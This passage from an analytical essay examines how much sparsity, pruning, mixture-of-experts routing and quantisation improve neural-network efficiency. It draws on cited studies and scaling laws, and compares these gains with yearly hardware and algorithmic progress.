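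Pruning and activation sparsity overlap more. In one expert that Park and colleagues examined at 95% sparsity, 284 of the 512 neurons were never active on a sample of Wikipedia text. Pruning them would shrink the expert by a factor of 2.2. But each token would still use about 26 neurons, now out of 228, so activation sparsity would save a factor of 9 instead of 20. The combined saving in the up and down matrices would remain a factor of 20, and only the gate matrix would gain anything extra from pruning.

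If we ignore this overlap, we can get an optimistic upper estimate by multiplying the factors of 7.2 from experts, 2.6 from inactive neurons and 2.5 from pruning three quarters of the weights. The feed-forward layers would then need 47 times fewer operations, but in the illustration with a 10% untouched share, the total gain would rise only from 5.7 to 6.7.

### Competition for memory

Forms of sparsity can also affect each other through memory. *The qs Inequality* (Adhinarayanan and Jayasena, 2026) argues that mixture-of-experts models have two disadvantages when they generate text. The stored experts leave less room for the key-value cache, so fewer users fit in a batch. The router then divides that smaller batch among many experts, so each weight the chip reads is used for fewer tokens.

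The name comes from comparing a mixture of experts with a dense model of equal quality. Let s be the share of experts that each token uses, and let q be the size of the dense model's feed-forward layers divided by the size of the active experts. When a batch is large enough to need every expert, the mixture reads 1/s times the weights of its active experts, while the dense model reads q times those weights. The mixture therefore reads 1/(qs) times as much as the dense model, which is eight times as much when each token uses 8 of 256 experts and q is 4.

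Adhinarayanan and Jayasena of AMD calculate that a dense model as good as DeepSeek-V3 would generate 4.5 times as many tokens per second as DeepSeek-V3 on texts of 128,000 tokens. They modelled this figure rather than measuring it, and it depends on an estimate of q. The formula also fails for small batches. With a single user, each token needs only the active experts, so the mixture reads 1/q as many weights as the dense model.

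A smaller cache can ease the competition. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1's compressed cache is 1/67 the size of GPT-3's per token. At 8,192 tokens of context, DeepSeek-R1 can process 128 texts per GPU at once and Llama 4 Maverick cannot, even though DeepSeek-R1 has 1.7 times as many weights. The smaller cache makes the experts more efficient by allowing larger batches, which give each expert more tokens. But a dense model with the same compressed cache would also benefit, and Adhinarayanan and Jayasena's comparison uses the same attention mechanism in both models.

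Unlike selecting tokens in attention, merging cache entries frees this memory. DeepSeek's V4-Pro merges cache entries, uses experts that leave 97% of its 1.6 trillion weights inactive for each token, and stores the routed experts in 4 bits. The smaller weights currently save memory and data movement but not arithmetic time. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, present chips multiply 4-bit weights by 8-bit activations no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers, though future chips could be a third more efficient.

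### Fewer weights or fewer bits

The storage savings from pruning and quantisation do not multiply, because quantisation shrinks the weights but not the index that pruning requires. With 4-bit weights, the 10,000 by 10,000 matrix from the section on memory takes up 400 Mbit. At 90% sparsity, the remaining values take 40 Mbit and the bitmap still takes 100 Mbit, for a total of 140 Mbit. Pruning therefore reduces storage by a factor of 2.9, compared with 4.4 for 8-bit weights.

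| Bits per weight | Dense | 90% sparse with a bitmap | Saving from pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,600 Mbit | 260 Mbit | 6.2 |
| 8 | 800 Mbit | 180 Mbit | 4.4 |
| 4 | 400 Mbit | 140 Mbit | 2.9 |
| 2 | 200 Mbit | 120 Mbit | 1.7 |
| 1 | 100 Mbit | 110 Mbit | 0.9 |

Going from 16 bits to 4 and pruning by a factor of 10 shrinks the matrix from 1,600 Mbit to 140, a factor of 11 rather than the 40 expected from multiplying the two savings. The difference comes from the index that records which weights remain. With one-bit weights, pruning makes the matrix larger, because the index takes up more space than pruning saves. A better index would help, and Verhelst and colleagues expect future number formats to combine quantisation and sparsity, which they see as parts of the same problem.

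*Pruning vs Quantization* (2023), by Kuzmin, Nagel and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm, compared the two methods as alternatives, with the same average number of bits per weight. Removing 75% of 16-bit weights leaves an average of 4 bits, so they compared it with 4-bit quantisation. They did not count the bits needed to record which weights remain, and this omission favours pruning.

They first calculated the error for weights that follow a bell curve, as many trained weights roughly do. Quantising the weights to 4 bits gave a signal-to-noise ratio of 19.1 decibels, meaning the squared error was about 1.2% of the sum of the squared weights. Pruning three quarters of the weights gave 5.6 decibels, or about 28%. The error from pruning was larger because it set those weights to zero, while quantisation moved each weight only a little.

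They then compressed nine trained networks and gave both versions equal further training. Four of the results, at an average of 4 bits per weight, were:

| Network | Original | 4-bit quantisation | 75% pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (accuracy) | 76.1% | 76.2% | 75.9% |
| MobileNet-V2, designed for phones (accuracy) | 71.7% | 70.9% | 48.0% |
| ViT, an image transformer (accuracy) | 81.3% | 80.4% | 72.4% |
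| OPT-350M (perplexity, lower is better) | 14.8 | 15.3 | 35.4 |

Pruning did better in a few cases of extreme compression. At an average of 2 bits, ResNet-50 scored 74.3% when pruned and 72.3% when quantised. Kuzmin and colleagues used magnitude pruning, and the better methods developed for language models would probably narrow the gap for OPT. Even so, their results suggest quantising first and pruning afterwards.

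They also found that quantisation itself creates zeros by rounding small weights to zero. On average, 35% of the weights in 4-bit versions of common networks were zero before any pruning. Removing these weights does not reduce accuracy further, and adding mild pruning to quantisation improved the balance between size and accuracy. But some of the sparsity in a pruned 4-bit model would have been there without pruning.

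### The loss of quality also multiplies

Scaling laws let us compare the methods at equal quality. In 2025, Frantar and colleagues measured how much a compressed weight is worth relative to an ordinary 16-bit one when a model trains in compressed form from the start. The table compares sparsity with quantisation of both weights and activations, on the assumption that halving the number of bits in a multiplication halves the time it takes.

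| Ideal reduction in computation | Value per weight with sparsity | Value per weight with quantisation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.871 (50% sparse) | 0.857 (8 bits) |
| 4 times | 0.622 (75% sparse) | 0.747 (4 bits) |

Sparsity and quantisation perform about equally well at a twofold reduction, but quantisation is clearly better at a fourfold reduction. Frantar and colleagues left combining the two for later work.

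Panferov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations*, tested it. They trained language models with 30 to 200 million weights, using various combinations of sparse weights, sparse activations and quantisation. The loss followed the usual scaling law for dense models, with the number of weights N replaced by N × ρ, where ρ (rho) is the value of a compressed weight, between 0 and 1. For a combination of methods, ρ was close to the product of the separate values:

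ρ(sparse and quantised) ≈ ρ(sparse) × ρ(quantised)

The effects of sparsity and quantisation roughly multiply. If sparsity makes each weight worth 0.9 of an uncompressed weight and quantisation makes it worth 0.8, a weight with both is worth 0.72. The same rule held for sparse weights combined with sparse activations. For sparse and quantised weights, the prediction errors were around 0.01, except at 2 bits, where the rule was less accurate. The models were tiny by present standards, so the rule may not hold for large ones.

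If the rule holds, sparsity can save little storage once the weights are quantised to a few bits. The next table combines the rule with the values that Frantar and colleagues measured for quantising the weights alone. The storage gain at equal quality is 16 × ρ divided by the average number of bits stored per original weight, including a bitmap where there are zeros.

| Weights | Bits stored per original weight | ρ | Storage gain at equal quality |
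|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit, dense | 4 | 0.923 | 3.7 |
| 4-bit, 50% sparse | 3 | 0.804 | 4.3 |
| 4-bit, 75% sparse | 2 | 0.574 | 4.6 |
| 2-bit, dense | 2 | 0.702 | 5.6 |
| 1-bit, dense | 1 | 0.466 | 7.5 |

Making a 4-bit model 50% sparse improves storage by only 16%. A developer who wants to save more memory would do better to use fewer bits.

Sparsity is more useful for saving arithmetic, where the index doesn't matter if the chip handles it without delay. Under the same rule, 4-bit weights and activations give a gain of 3.0 at equal quality and 75% sparsity gives 2.5, so together they give about 7.4. This calculation assumes a chip that skips scattered zeros at full speed, and covers only the layers with compressed weights. Panferov and colleagues' result therefore supports multiplying the gains, but each gain is much smaller than its ideal value, and the ideal combined reduction is 16.

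### How many years of progress is a hundredfold gain?

Lu writes overall efficiency as the product of four factors: silicon, number formats, model architecture and the systems that run the model. Lu calls the formula only a rough guide because the factors interact strongly, as the examples of memory and 4-bit weights show. It is still useful for comparing a gain from sparsity with progress elsewhere.

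Rahman estimated that the energy efficiency of leading chips improves by 40% a year. At that rate, hardware takes about 13.7 years to become 100 times as efficient. Rahman compared chips at 16 bits, so the estimate does not include gains from smaller number formats.

Algorithms appear to improve much faster. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the training computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of about six each year. At that rate, a hundredfold gain takes about 2.6 years.

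This figure is based on scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, combined into a single scale of capability. In three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, capability rose by an estimated average of 0.168 points each time computation increased by a factor of e (about 2.72). Leading models improved by 0.297 points a year beyond what their extra computation explained. Efficiency therefore grew by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

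The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1 to 50 times a year. A hundredfold gain would take 14 months at the top of that range and would never happen at the bottom, since a factor of 1 means no improvement. Most of the uncertainty comes from the three Llama families, because the newest implies a gain of about 20 times a year and the other two imply 4 or 5.

| Gain | Years at 40% a year (hardware) | Years at sixfold a year (algorithms) |
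|---|---|---|
| 2.6 (pruned language models at equal quality) | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| 5.7 (the illustration) | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| 7.2 (experts in Ling-mini-beta) | 5.9 | 1.1 |
| 100 (the upper bound of 2021) | 13.7 | 2.6 |

The last column may count some of the same progress twice. Ho and colleagues define algorithmic progress as any reduction in the training computation needed for a given capability, which includes the savings from mixture-of-experts models. Switching from a dense model to one that needs 7.2 times less training computation would equal slightly more than a year of the estimated progress. Sparsity may therefore already be part of the sixfold rate, so multiplying the two would be wrong. The rate also describes training, while much of the 2021 claim concerns the storage and computation that finished models need.

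Sparsity has a smaller role in Dally's forecast than in the 2021 survey. In his 2024 slides, he expected a further factor of 10 from sparsity, number formats and data movement combined, but gave no date. If the three contributed equally, sparsity would provide a factor of about 2.2. He expected another factor of 10 to 100 from more efficient and more specialised models. His examples include small models that learn from larger ones and hybrids that replace some of the attention with a fixed-size memory. Multiplying the two forecasts gives a factor of 100 to 1,000, but most of that gain would come from sources other than skipping zeros.
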